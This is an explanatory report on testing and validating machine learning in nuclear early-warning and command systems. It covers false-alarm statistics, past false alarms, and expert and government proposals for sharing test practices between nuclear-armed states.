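# Sharing testing and validation practices for AI in nuclear command systems

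## What does AI do in nuclear warning, and what does testing it mean?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and communication links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit orders to its nuclear forces. Early warning is the part of NC3 that detects and tracks missile launches and judges whether they are an attack. Computers have helped with this work since the 1950s. Militaries are now considering using machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write each one. Several expert groups have proposed that nuclear-armed states tell one another how they test such software.

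### From launch to decision

The American system is the example here because it is the best documented. If a missile leaves a silo in Russia, infrared satellites can detect the heat from its engine, probably within a minute. Bruce Blair, a nuclear security researcher quoted in the NZ Herald, gave that figure for a North Korean launch and said two radar sites in Alaska would pick up the missile within a few minutes. Satellites would also detect a Russian launch before radar did, but the timing of radar contact would depend on the flight path.

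Radar matters because it relies on different physics from infrared sensors. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but radar would detect no missile there. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study of American NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists, uses the term "dual phenomenology" for the requirement that a warning should rest on several independent sources.

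People then assess the sensor data in a series of conferences over secure lines. In the first, they examine the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, the president and senior commanders join a missile attack conference, and a final conference oversees the sending of any orders. In 1979 an error with a training tape at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, set off a false warning. Officers held a threat assessment conference but did not go on to a missile attack conference.

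All of this has to happen quickly. NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear risks, estimates that a missile from Russia would take about thirty minutes to arrive, and part of that time is needed to establish whether the attack is real. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast, or hypersonic weapons, could leave only minutes in total.

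The hurry comes from the option to launch under attack, which means firing land-based missiles after Russian missiles are in the air but before they destroy their targets. Only the president can give that order, and nobody can countermand it if the warning turns out to be false. Congress was concerned enough to request a study of ways to lengthen the decision time. The resulting study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, records the worry that the United States might launch on a false warning.

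### Where machine learning could enter

Nuclear warning has used automation since at least the 1960s, when American radars filtered cluttered returns. By the 1970s, satellites were matching infrared signatures to separate missile plumes from the background. Saltini's 2023 report for the European Leadership Network, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, counts such rule-based programs as AI and notes that they work well where inputs are predictable and less well in complex, uncertain situations. Machine learning may do better in those situations, but its reasoning is much harder to inspect.

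AI could be used at nearly every step of nuclear warning. In detection, a model could decide whether a bright spot is a rocket plume or a reflection. In tracking, it could join successive detections into one path and discard paths that no missile would follow. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes similar software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. In classification, a model could identify the type of rocket and predict where it is going. It could also monitor the sensors themselves and flag a faulty one before its data set off an alarm.

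Fusion means combining satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single picture. In September 2026, the Pentagon sought software to do this through its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military (Peck 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* notice requires the software to display data within five seconds of its arrival, with a goal of two seconds. Each output must carry a confidence score and a record of where its data came from. The alerts are meant to support workflows ranging from an analyst checking each one to full automation. The notice is a request for proposals, so it shows what the Pentagon wants but isn't evidence that it already has such software.

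The last step is decision support, in which software sorts, summarises or interprets information for commanders, or suggests options, but does not issue orders. Hays imagines something like a war game running in near real time that would estimate how an adversary might react to each American move.

AI outside NC3 can also influence the information that reaches the president. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that intelligence and conventional military systems feed into nuclear decisions, and that leaders may not know when AI has shaped what they see. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, adds that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Even someone with full access would therefore find it hard to list all the AI in nuclear command.

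### What is on the public record

The US record shows more interest and development than use. Agahi writes that existing warning systems are semi-automated and that human operators still interpret their output. Hays finds no explicit policy decision to put AI at critical decision points in NC3. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority than other uses of AI, although work continues in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. None of these sources documents a machine-learning classifier in service in the American nuclear warning chain.

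Shanahan goes further and writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into NC3. But in March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, testifying as commander of US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, said that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of opportunities to move towards adopting AI in "the nuclear systems architecture". His testimony names no system, but it reads as a statement of intent and is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's claim. The disagreement is also partly about definitions, since under Saltini's broad definition AI has been in NC3 for decades.

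Other states have published much less. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, separates official documents from technical, media and industry reports. Saltini does something similar for China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom, using evidence up to 2023. Many entries below record where someone thinks AI would be useful, which is weaker than evidence that a state uses it.

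| State | Official sources | Reports, expert opinion and inference |
|---|---|---|
| China | A November 2025 white paper lists early warning and command and control among the capabilities of its nuclear force (Saalman). Officials name command decision-making as a major area for military AI (Saltini). | A state missile company reportedly began work in 2015 on deep learning for recognising targets and on combining data from several radars. An air force academy has reportedly worked on predicting the paths of hypersonic weapons (Saalman). |
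| Russia | Saltini's comparison of possible uses cites expert views only. | Experts describe current use in guarding sites and in day-to-day decision support, and see promise in faster threat detection (Saltini). |
| France | Officials see a use for AI in processing information and improving early warning (Saltini). | Experts agree about early threat detection (Saltini). |
| United Kingdom | Officials see a use for AI in combining intelligence data and supporting military planning (Saltini). | Experts extend the case to early warning (Saltini). |
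| India | A 2022 defence ministry survey of military AI never uses the word "nuclear" (Saalman). | There are signs of AI in the manufacture of nuclear-capable missiles (Saalman). |

Neither survey covers Pakistan, North Korea or Israel. Several governments have pledged to keep a human in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but such a pledge leaves open most questions about the software that informs that human.

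### The four parts of TEVV

Engineers call the checks on a system TEVV, short for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. An example helps to distinguish these terms. A classifier, which is a program that sorts inputs into categories, might receive data on a rocket in its first minutes of flight and have to label it as a space launch or a missile attack. It produces a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the rocket looks more like an attack.

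Telling a missile from a space launch is hard because both start as a hot plume climbing through the atmosphere, and the clearest difference, the path, emerges only later. The path can also mislead, because a rocket that reaches orbit is not necessarily harmless. Saalman notes that in August 2021 China tested a hypersonic glide vehicle that travelled through low orbit before heading for its target.

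Engineers test the classifier's behaviour by running it on, say, 1,000 space launches and 1,000 attacks and recording every score. The launch data can be real recordings, but most of the attack data has to be simulated because no state has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack.

Evaluation means judging the results. If the classifier misses 80 of the 1,000 attacks, evaluators need to know whether those 80 are scattered at random or were all launched from submarines, and whether missing 80 is acceptable. The measurements can't settle whether it is acceptable, so someone has to decide what is good enough, and for what purpose.

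Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, the written list of what it must do. If the specification requires an answer within two seconds and a confidence score with each alert, verification checks whether the classifier delivers both every time, including when a sensor fails halfway through.

Validation checks that the system suits its real use. A classifier can pass verification but fail validation if its specification is wrong. For example, if the specification described an attack as hundreds of missiles at once, a classifier that met it might label a single missile from a submarine as a space launch. Verification would not reveal the problem, because it only checks the software against the specification.

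In real use, people also decide how much to trust the score. In the exercises behind Saltini's report, many participants abandoned AI for traditional systems, while younger participants tended to trust its output. The same score could therefore have quite different effects depending on who was on duty, and testing the software alone would not reveal this.

The United States already has a process with similar aims. It certifies its main warning satellites for nuclear use, formally establishing that they will perform exactly as intended even under attack. The directives for this are secret. Hays warns that newer networks, which mix military and commercial satellites, are arriving faster than officials can work out how to certify them. Hays also asks how officials could provide the same assurance once machine learning helps combine the networks' data. DIU's notice at least requires bidders to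 document their models and their training and test data so that the government can evaluate them.

### False alarms and missed detections

The classifier can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a warning of attack when there is none, and a missed detection is a real attack that the classifier does not report. Which happens more often depends partly on the threshold, the score above which the classifier raises an alarm.

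Suppose that, with the threshold at 0.5, 20 of the 1,000 space launches score above it and cause false alarms, while 10 of the 1,000 attacks score below it and go unreported. If engineers raise the threshold to 0.9 to reduce false alarms, only one space launch might cause an alarm, but 80 attacks might go unreported. With the same sensors and model, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Better sensors or a better model can reduce both, because they move the two sets of scores further apart.

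With 300 space launches a year, a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 launches would mean a false alarm roughly every three years. Because attacks are rare, nearly every alarm would be false. Suppose one launch in 100,000 is an attack. Ten million launches would then include 100 attacks, and the stricter classifier would catch 92 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

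This is the arithmetic behind the rule about independent sensors. Suppose a second classifier works from different sensors and has the same error rates, and only alarms that both classifiers raise are counted. If their mistakes are independent, false alarms fall from about 10,000 to about 10. Nearly nine in ten alarms are then real, but the pair catches only about 85 of the 100 attacks.

The whole gain depends on that independence. Two classifiers that learned from the same simulated attacks may well make the same mistakes, and the second would then add little except false reassurance. Participants in Saltini's exercises similarly stressed the value of separate warning systems that do not rely on the same AI data sources.

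The right threshold depends on what a state fears most, so calculation cannot determine it. A government that expects a first strike to destroy its missiles in their silos will want few missed detections and may accept more false alarms. A government whose submarines would survive can wait for better evidence.

### Why a rival would want to know

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals, such as exchanging information. It does not have to limit any weapon. Examples include the hotline between Washington and Moscow and advance notice of a space launch, which would directly help the officers reading the classifier's score because they would know to expect a rocket. Telling a rival how one tests warning software would also be a confidence-building measure.

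Nuclear rivals have reason to want each other's warning software to work well, even though rivals normally don't care about the quality of each other's software or would prefer it to be bad. A missed detection mainly harms the state that missed the attack, but a false alarm can harm people in another country. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States received false warnings several times during the Cold War. If an American classifier labelled a Russian satellite launch as an attack, and the president believed it in the few minutes available and launched missiles in response, those missiles would kill people in Russia. A Russian error could kill Americans in the same way.

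## Who has proposed sharing test practices, and what have governments accepted?

Since at least 2021, researchers have proposed that rival militaries tell one another how they test AI. No published agreement commits a nuclear-armed state to do so. Most proposals concern military AI in general, and only some deal with nuclear command. They range from a public statement on the importance of testing to common standards with inspectors.

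### Publishing the process but not the results

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out an early version of the proposal to share test practices in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They worried that militaries would cut testing short. If a state expects its rival to field an AI system soon, it may rush its own into service, and the rival may then rush for the same reason. Both could end up with unsafe systems that neither wanted.

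Horowitz and Scharre list four measures that might ease this pressure. National security leaders could publicly stress that military AI needs thorough testing. States could publish details of their test processes without revealing what any particular system can do. They could agree on international standards for good testing. Civilian scientists from rival countries could work together on AI safety, in the spirit of the 1975 American-Soviet space mission Apollo-Soyuz.

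The US military's approach to legal reviews of new weapons is a precedent for publishing test processes. The military urges other countries to carry out strict reviews but does not share its own reviews of specific weapons. Similarly, a state might explain which stages a system must pass and who must approve it, while keeping the test scores secret.

Even this much openness could help an adversary, since a rival that learns to test better will probably field better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre suggest limiting the exchange to how the bureaucracy works, because technical details would help the rival more. They leave open whether a capable adversary is more dangerous than an accident-prone one. Many officers would presumably prefer the accident-prone adversary when the weapon is a drone or an anti-ship missile. The case for helping a rival test its systems is stronger for missile warning,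 because a rival's false alarm could lead to a launch.

The 2021 CNAS paper does not apply its testing measures to missile warning. Its two specific nuclear measures are an agreement that humans will control every launch decision and a ban on uncrewed aircraft and vessels that carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that direct talks between militaries would let each side ask about the other's use of AI in nuclear operations. They offer all these ideas for discussion and do not advocate any particular one.

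### A war game about AI in nuclear command

Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) looked directly at nuclear command in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*. They worked with the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and the State Department's arms control bureau sponsored the study. It included a table-top exercise in which players talked through an invented crisis involving four fictional countries, acting as national security advisers to a leader.

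The exercise added AI in stages. It began with separate uses of AI in nuclear command, which an adversary then tried to match and outdo. Next, AI combined separate data streams and fed the result into decision-support software. In later rounds, players had to deal with attacks on that software and consider AI tools for targeting.

The players made TEVV a top priority for every system they saw. They wanted to know where the data came from, whether an enemy could have tampered with it, and how to tell expected from unexpected behaviour. They trusted human advisers more than software. Some were willing to leave the AI running during the crisis to measure its accuracy, although they were not comfortable acting on its output. These players evidently did not think earlier testing was sufficient.

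The players also feared that an adversary might skip reliability tests in the rush to get a system working. Some saw a benefit in giving rivals testing tools, because states would then measure performance the same way and because more reliable nuclear systems would make war less likely. But they also thought that sharing too much would help adversaries improve their own systems, the same dilemma Horowitz and Scharre had described.

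The strength of this finding depends on who took part. Wehsener and colleagues included AI researchers at every stage and believe that decision-makers with little technical background would have produced very different results. The policy specialists who played tended to distrust whatever they found hard to understand, and they could not tell whether the systems in the game were realistic. The exercise is therefore decent evidence that people who understand AI will ask about testing, but weaker evidence that a president's advisers would do so in a real crisis. Wehsener and colleagues also write that the Russian and Chinese governments had largely avoided discussing these risks, so the study reveals little about how either would respond to questions about testing.

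The study ends with a set of scales that rank possible measures by effort and by how much international cooperation they need. On the scale for AI safety and assurance, the easiest step is a public statement, such as an American official announcing that the United States will write internal TEVV standards for nuclear weapon systems and be bound by them. Talks between states, national declarations and bilateral agreements are in the middle. States could use these to agree on what good testing of nuclear systems involves, to share standards with allies and possibly adversaries, or simply to acknowledge that AI systems can break. The most demanding step is an agreement among several countries on TEVV standards, with inspections to verify that they comply.

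The steps differ in how much a rival must take on trust. A public statement is easy to make, but a rival cannot check it. Inspections would give the rival something to check, but the inspectors would need some access to systems that states guard very closely.

### Twenty-two practices from a mixed group of experts

In December 2024 a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper on testing military AI. It took them nearly two years, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). They worked through a track 2 dialogue, a series of meetings between people who do not represent their governments. Participants in earlier meetings, some of them from Russia, included academics and former officials with military, diplomatic, intelligence and legal backgrounds.

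Two American participants, the retired US Air Force general Shanahan and a former senior official who spoke anonymously, described the talks to a reporter for DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The former official recalled that the Chinese side preferred to begin with broad principles. The Americans answered with scenarios. In one, a weapon from one fictional country hits another's plane and kills the pilot, and the first country blames its algorithm.

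The participants soon agreed that nobody would believe this explanation. A state could not show that the death was an accident unless it had already done much work on safety standards and on making its technology transparent. This is perhaps the most concrete argument for sharing test practices in peacetime, because a government that knows nothing about how its rival tests a system has little basis for judging the rival's claim that the system failed.

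The talks also exposed differences over acceptable error rates. A Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 per cent. The Americans asked whether a 25 per cent risk of an accident was acceptable, and the official asked in reply whether the cost was one dead American. The former US official thought this may have been a joke. Even if it was, two states could use the same test methods and disagree about what counts as a pass.

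Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the two sides also talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions. The term NC3 poses a similar problem. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that NC3 in China refers mainly to the software for technical command systems. The American term also covers the infrastructure for monitoring events, planning and directing forces. If the two countries promised to describe how they test AI in NC3, they might describe different things.

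The full list of practices, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, has 22 entries. Ten deal with design and development, five with deployment, and seven with standards, incidents and confidence-building. Much of the list is ordinary good engineering. For example, it recommends that developers plan for testing from the start and that militaries retest a system whenever they update it or move it to a new setting. It also recommends testing whether human operators can supervise the system under operational conditions.

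Some entries are harder to apply to nuclear warning. The experts want test data from conditions as close as possible to real use, with synthetic data as a supplement where real data is scarce. There is no real data on a large missile attack for synthetic data to supplement. For generative AI, the experts ask that errors in critical decision-support systems stay within "negligible limits", which testers must specify. The experts give no figure, so each state would have to decide what is negligible.

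Under one practice, which mentions strategic command and control systems by name, test plans should identify the catastrophic errors that could occur in operation and explain how to prevent, detect and correct them. "Red teams", whose job is to attack a design and its assumptions, should look for unexpected errors before deployment. For the classifier in the previous section, a test plan might list mislabelling a satellite launch as an attack, and explain which independent sensor would reveal the mistake and how quickly.

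Several of the practices concern relations between states. Governments should talk to one another and share what they have learned from developing and using military AI, including lessons about TEVV standards. They should also publish parts of their testing processes, and the list includes some kinds of document they could release.

The experts go into more detail about accidents, asking governments to consider common standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" involving military AI. These standards would cover which incidents call for an investigation, whether it should stay within one country, how to protect classified information, and how much the state should disclose afterwards.

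The former US official explained that China would probably not let American investigators examine one of its accidents, and that the United States would be equally unwilling. Each state would therefore investigate its own accidents, and the standards would give the other state some reason to believe that the investigators would find the cause and that the faulty system would stay out of service until engineers had fixed it. A false missile warning seems an obvious candidate for such an investigation, although the experts do not mention one.

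The white paper is valuable mainly because Chinese and American experts agreed on the same specific text. It is nonbinding, and the experts ask governments to consider which practices could go into a legally or politically binding agreement. The Pentagon, at least, knew about the work. DefenseScoop reported that the American team met officials from its policy and emerging technology offices before the Thailand meeting and planned to meet them again afterwards.

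### Proposals for the United States and China

Qi Haotian, a Chinese scholar, has since suggested that the two countries might one day try "limited and localized sharing of testing and validation practices", together with some safety information about algorithms, to lower the risk of a serious misjudgment. The suggestion appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). Qi words the idea very cautiously ("perhaps even, in the future") and does not specify which systems or practices the exchange would cover.

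Other contributors to the collection differ on how far cooperation should go. Xiao Qian favours joint discussions about evaluating AI and testing its safety, without singling out nuclear systems. Sun Chenghao expects openness about nuclear weapons to be hard to achieve in the near term, and would rather build on existing agreements of principle than rush into technical cooperation between militaries. Sun also considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic, and proposes that the two sides divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps and look for the risks at each. This breakdown could help prepare for an exchange about testing, since a classifier for satellite images needs different tests from a program that summarises intelligence.

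In September 2026 another pair of experts published proposals on incidents and red lines, described in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had both taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3. Jiang wants a rule that AI may never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments cannot use the same phrase for different levels of automation.

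Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that a strange AI operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating the operation. Qi proposes a similar hotline and lists what a first message might contain, such as the time of the event, the sector affected and any signs of faked data. Neither hotline would carry information about testing.

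But hotlines between the two countries have a poor record. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University cited by AsiaOne, points out that Chinese officials did not take American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. Freeman adds that the Chinese system may need days to settle on a response. An exchange about testing would avoid this problem, because officials could conduct it over months in peacetime. It could also make later hotline messages easier to believe, for the reason the fictional plane incident illustrates.

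### Proposals for all nuclear-armed states

Some proposals would bring in more countries. Su and colleagues want clear principles on accountability, safety and reliability testing, backed by safety standards and oversight. They suggest that nuclear-armed states jointly identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. They propose holding these discussions at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and in the working groups of Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND), an initiative that brings together states with and without nuclear weapons.

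From January 2022 to December 2024, experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the countries with permanent seats on the Security Council, held an unofficial dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which supported the process.

Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, launched a project in November 2026 to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that China and the United States might both accept. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, had expired that February with no successor. Perry World House argues that agreement may be easier to reach on AI than on other nuclear topics, partly because much of the technology comes from private companies, so the standards and practices for testing it are already partly public. Governments could refer to these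 in an agreement more easily than to classified programmes.

Published standards could help with the wording of an agreement. For example, two states could both promise to follow an existing standard for documenting training data instead of writing their own. But standards for commercial software are unlikely to address the hardest part of testing a warning system, which is judging whether simulated attacks resemble real ones.

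### Reviews that stay at home

The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* consists of recommendations and questions governments can ask themselves about new technology in NC3, including AI. One recommendation is to use such technology only in applications where the state has tested it thoroughly. The accompanying questions cover how the state ensures this and which metrics and benchmarks it uses to decide whether a system has met its requirements.

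Other questions cover how a state looks for signs that operators rely too much on automated output, and how it tests NC3 for weaknesses that hackers could exploit. The framework also includes a public pledge to keep new technology out of NC3 unless it is "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy". Rivals would not hear a state's answers to the questions, but if several states worked through the same list, they would have comparable material to discuss later.

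The framework recommends regular fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own safeguards against mistaken, accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. The questions for these reviews include whether the state repeats them as technology and threats change, and whether each review follows up the findings of the last. Congress ordered such a review of American nuclear weapons and NC3 in the defence act for 2022.

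NTI has held workshops on fail-safe reviews with participants from several nuclear-armed states. These workshops are the closest thing to an existing exchange of test practices, because they bring rivals together to discuss how a state should check its own nuclear systems. Participants can compare ways of organising a review without revealing its findings. There is no public record that they have exchanged findings from national reviews, or test data and results for any warning system.

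The table compares the main proposals by what states would exchange, who would take part and how binding the arrangement would be.

| Proposal | What states would exchange | Who would take part | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2021 | General descriptions of test processes, and common standards | Any military power, or a group of like-minded states | Voluntary, with no enforcement of the standards |
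| Wehsener and colleagues | Anything from a statement about testing to agreed standards | One state alone, a pair of states or many | From a statement by one official to an agreement with inspections |
| *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* | Lessons learned, parts of test processes and some information about incidents | All governments that develop military AI | Voluntary, with a binding agreement as a later option |
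| Qi, in Xiao and colleagues | Limited test practices and safety information about algorithms | China and the United States | Not specified |
| Sisson and Jiang, in AsiaOne | Messages about AI incidents | China and the United States | Red lines for the two governments to agree |
| Su and colleagues | Views on which features of AI are destabilising | Nuclear-armed states, with wider forums for other countries | Principles, with standards and oversight to support them |
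| European Leadership Network | Public pledges only | Each state separately | Voluntary |

### What governments have accepted

Governments have accepted far less than the experts propose, and most of what they have accepted concerns human control. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). The commitment covers only that decision, not warning software or how it is tested.

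The talks resumed under President Donald Trump. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a government dialogue on AI. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

The technology news site ChinaTechNews printed the U.S. and Chinese announcements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and leave its agenda open. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

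Lonergan points out that the arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification and is inclined to judge them as confidence-building measures. They have the right general aim. Before the September summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was preparing the agreement for the United States, spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. An exchange about testing would fit this description, and the announced terms would allow but not require it.

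An exchange would also need officials to run it. In China, the obvious choice is the Foreign Ministry department that handles both AI and nuclear weapons and missiles. In the United States, several bodies share responsibility for AI, including the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon, according to AsiaOne. The US government would first have to decide which of them could speak for the people who test American warning systems.

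Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This is broader than the 2024 statement because it applies to all military decisions. But the evidence for it is weaker, because the report relies on Bessent's remarks to CNBC and quotes no written text. Those remarks do not mention testing.

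In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution inviting states to submit their views on military AI. Russia and North Korea voted against it. In late 2025, the Assembly adopted another resolution, on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, which the United States and Russia opposed. Resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so neither could oblige a state to exchange test methods.

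National and joint declarations come a little closer to the subject of sharing test practices. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Qi, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, describes its purpose as responsible use under international law, with safeguards against accidents and unintended escalation. States that endorse the declaration agree that they should test military AI rigorously throughout its life. But each state tests its own systems and does not have to disclose how. China and Russia did not endorse the declaration in 2023. China has its own position paper on military AI, which Qi considers similar in spirit. China argues that the rules should be written at the United Nations.

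## How much can tests show when no attack has ever been recorded?

Engineers who test warning software have plenty of real data, but very little of it resembles a large nuclear attack. They can therefore learn much more about false alarms than about missed detections. Every day without an attack is a real test of whether the software gives false alarms, but testing whether it would detect hundreds of nuclear missiles requires simulating them.

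### What sensors have and have not recorded

Lieutenant General David Miller of the U.S. Space Force said in July 2025 that its warning crews had tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years.

A state's own missile tests provide the cleanest data, because engineers know exactly what flew, when and where. Foreign missile tests and space launches add variety, although observers may have to guess the type of rocket. American crews already practise on real launches without advance notice, according to Nuño and Standley in War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*. But most test flights involve one rocket leaving a known range. A classifier could do well on them by learning where the ranges are, which would not help it recognise a missile launched from a submarine.

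Missile attacks in regional wars come closer to a nuclear attack. In January 2020 the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a group of American warning satellites, detected more than a dozen missiles that Iran fired at US personnel in Iraq, according to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* describes launches as typically single events but notes that the numbers have grown since that attack. In October 2024 Iran fired roughly 200 missiles at Israel in one night. However, the missiles in both attacks carried conventional warheads and had much shorter ranges than those Russia or China would fire at the United States.

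SBIRS satellites also pick up heat from thousands of events a year that have nothing to do with missiles, such as fires, explosions and plane crashes. Testers can use this data to see what sets off a false alarm. The satellites send raw infrared scenes to the ground, according to a fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Defense (2023), so engineers could in principle replay old scenes through new software. A state with few or no warning satellites would have far less to replay.

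No sensor has recorded hundreds of long-range missiles taking off within minutes, with overlapping plumes and crossing tracks, and no state has seen the decoys a rival is saving for a real war. There is now a little experience of sensors under attack. General Whiting said in August 2026 that key radars had been hit in the Iran war, according to *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to 'evolve'* (Novelly, 2026). But nuclear explosions in space could blind or destroy many satellites at once, and the last such explosions were in 1962, before any country had warning satellites in regular service.

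Chernavskikh, writing for SIPRI (2024), lists the lack of good data among the factors that could slow the use of advanced AI in nuclear systems. Saltini expects that any deep learning model for NC3 would have to learn largely from synthetic data. If every attack in the data is simulated and every harmless launch is real, a classifier can get a perfect test score by learning to tell simulated data from real data. It might then label a real attack as harmless because the data isn't simulated.

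### Lessons from three false alarms

Past false alarms are useful data too, although there are few of them and each had a different cause.

In June 1980, screens at American command posts showed a changing number of incoming missiles, but the satellites and radars had detected none. A computer chip had failed in the equipment that passed warnings from NORAD to other headquarters. This equipment constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to other digits. Even a perfect classifier would not have prevented the alarm. Testers have to check the whole chain, including the equipment that passes on the result, and see what happens when parts of it break.

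In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds at an unusual angle. The report passed the prescribed checks, and regulations required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to send it on. Petrov thought the Americans were unlikely to attack with only five missiles and decided the report was probably a false alarm, as the Bavarian research institute bidt recounts in *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*.

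One lesson of the 1983 false alarm is that tests should include rare combinations of sun, cloud and satellite position. But like testers today, Petrov had no data on real attacks, and he relied on the assumption that the Americans would begin a war with hundreds of missiles. Engineers who simulate only attacks of that size build the same assumption into their classifier. Such a classifier would have given the right answer in 1983, but it could miss a small attack.

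In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a rocket off Norway that looked like a missile from a submarine, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights and was larger than the ones Norway had launched before. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. The radar itself had worked properly. To catch this kind of failure, testers would have to try unfamiliar rockets and check that outside information reaches the people who need it. (Launch notices can also help engineers label their recordings.)

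A tester who had turned the 1980 and 1983 errors into test cases would still not have been ready for the 1995 false alarm. Testing against past false alarms is good protection against repeats, but it gives little idea of how many other causes there are.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a classifier fails with probability *p* each time it judges a launch, independently of its other results. The chance that it judges *n* launches without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

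A tester who sees no failures wants to know how large *p* could still be. The usual method is to find the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, *n* tests would produce no failures less than one time in twenty. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

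To show that a classifier fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a tester needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. If the true failure rate is half the permitted rate, the tester should expect a few failures, and a formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a requirement of about 77,000 random tests.

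Testing can easily miss a rare failure. A classifier that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 trials without a mistake. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that finding a failure shows that failure is possible, but neither finding one nor finding none establishes that the failure rate is low enough.

By this rule, a classifier that judged 3,000 recorded launches without a false alarm would probably have a false alarm rate below one in 1,000 on launches like those. No large nuclear attack has ever been recorded, so real data sets no limit on how often the classifier would miss one.

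The rule also works with days instead of launches. Engineers could run new software alongside the existing system, without anyone acting on its output, and count the days without a false alarm. After ten clean years, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms occur less than once every 3.3 years on average. To claim less than one every ten years with the same confidence, they would need thirty clean years.

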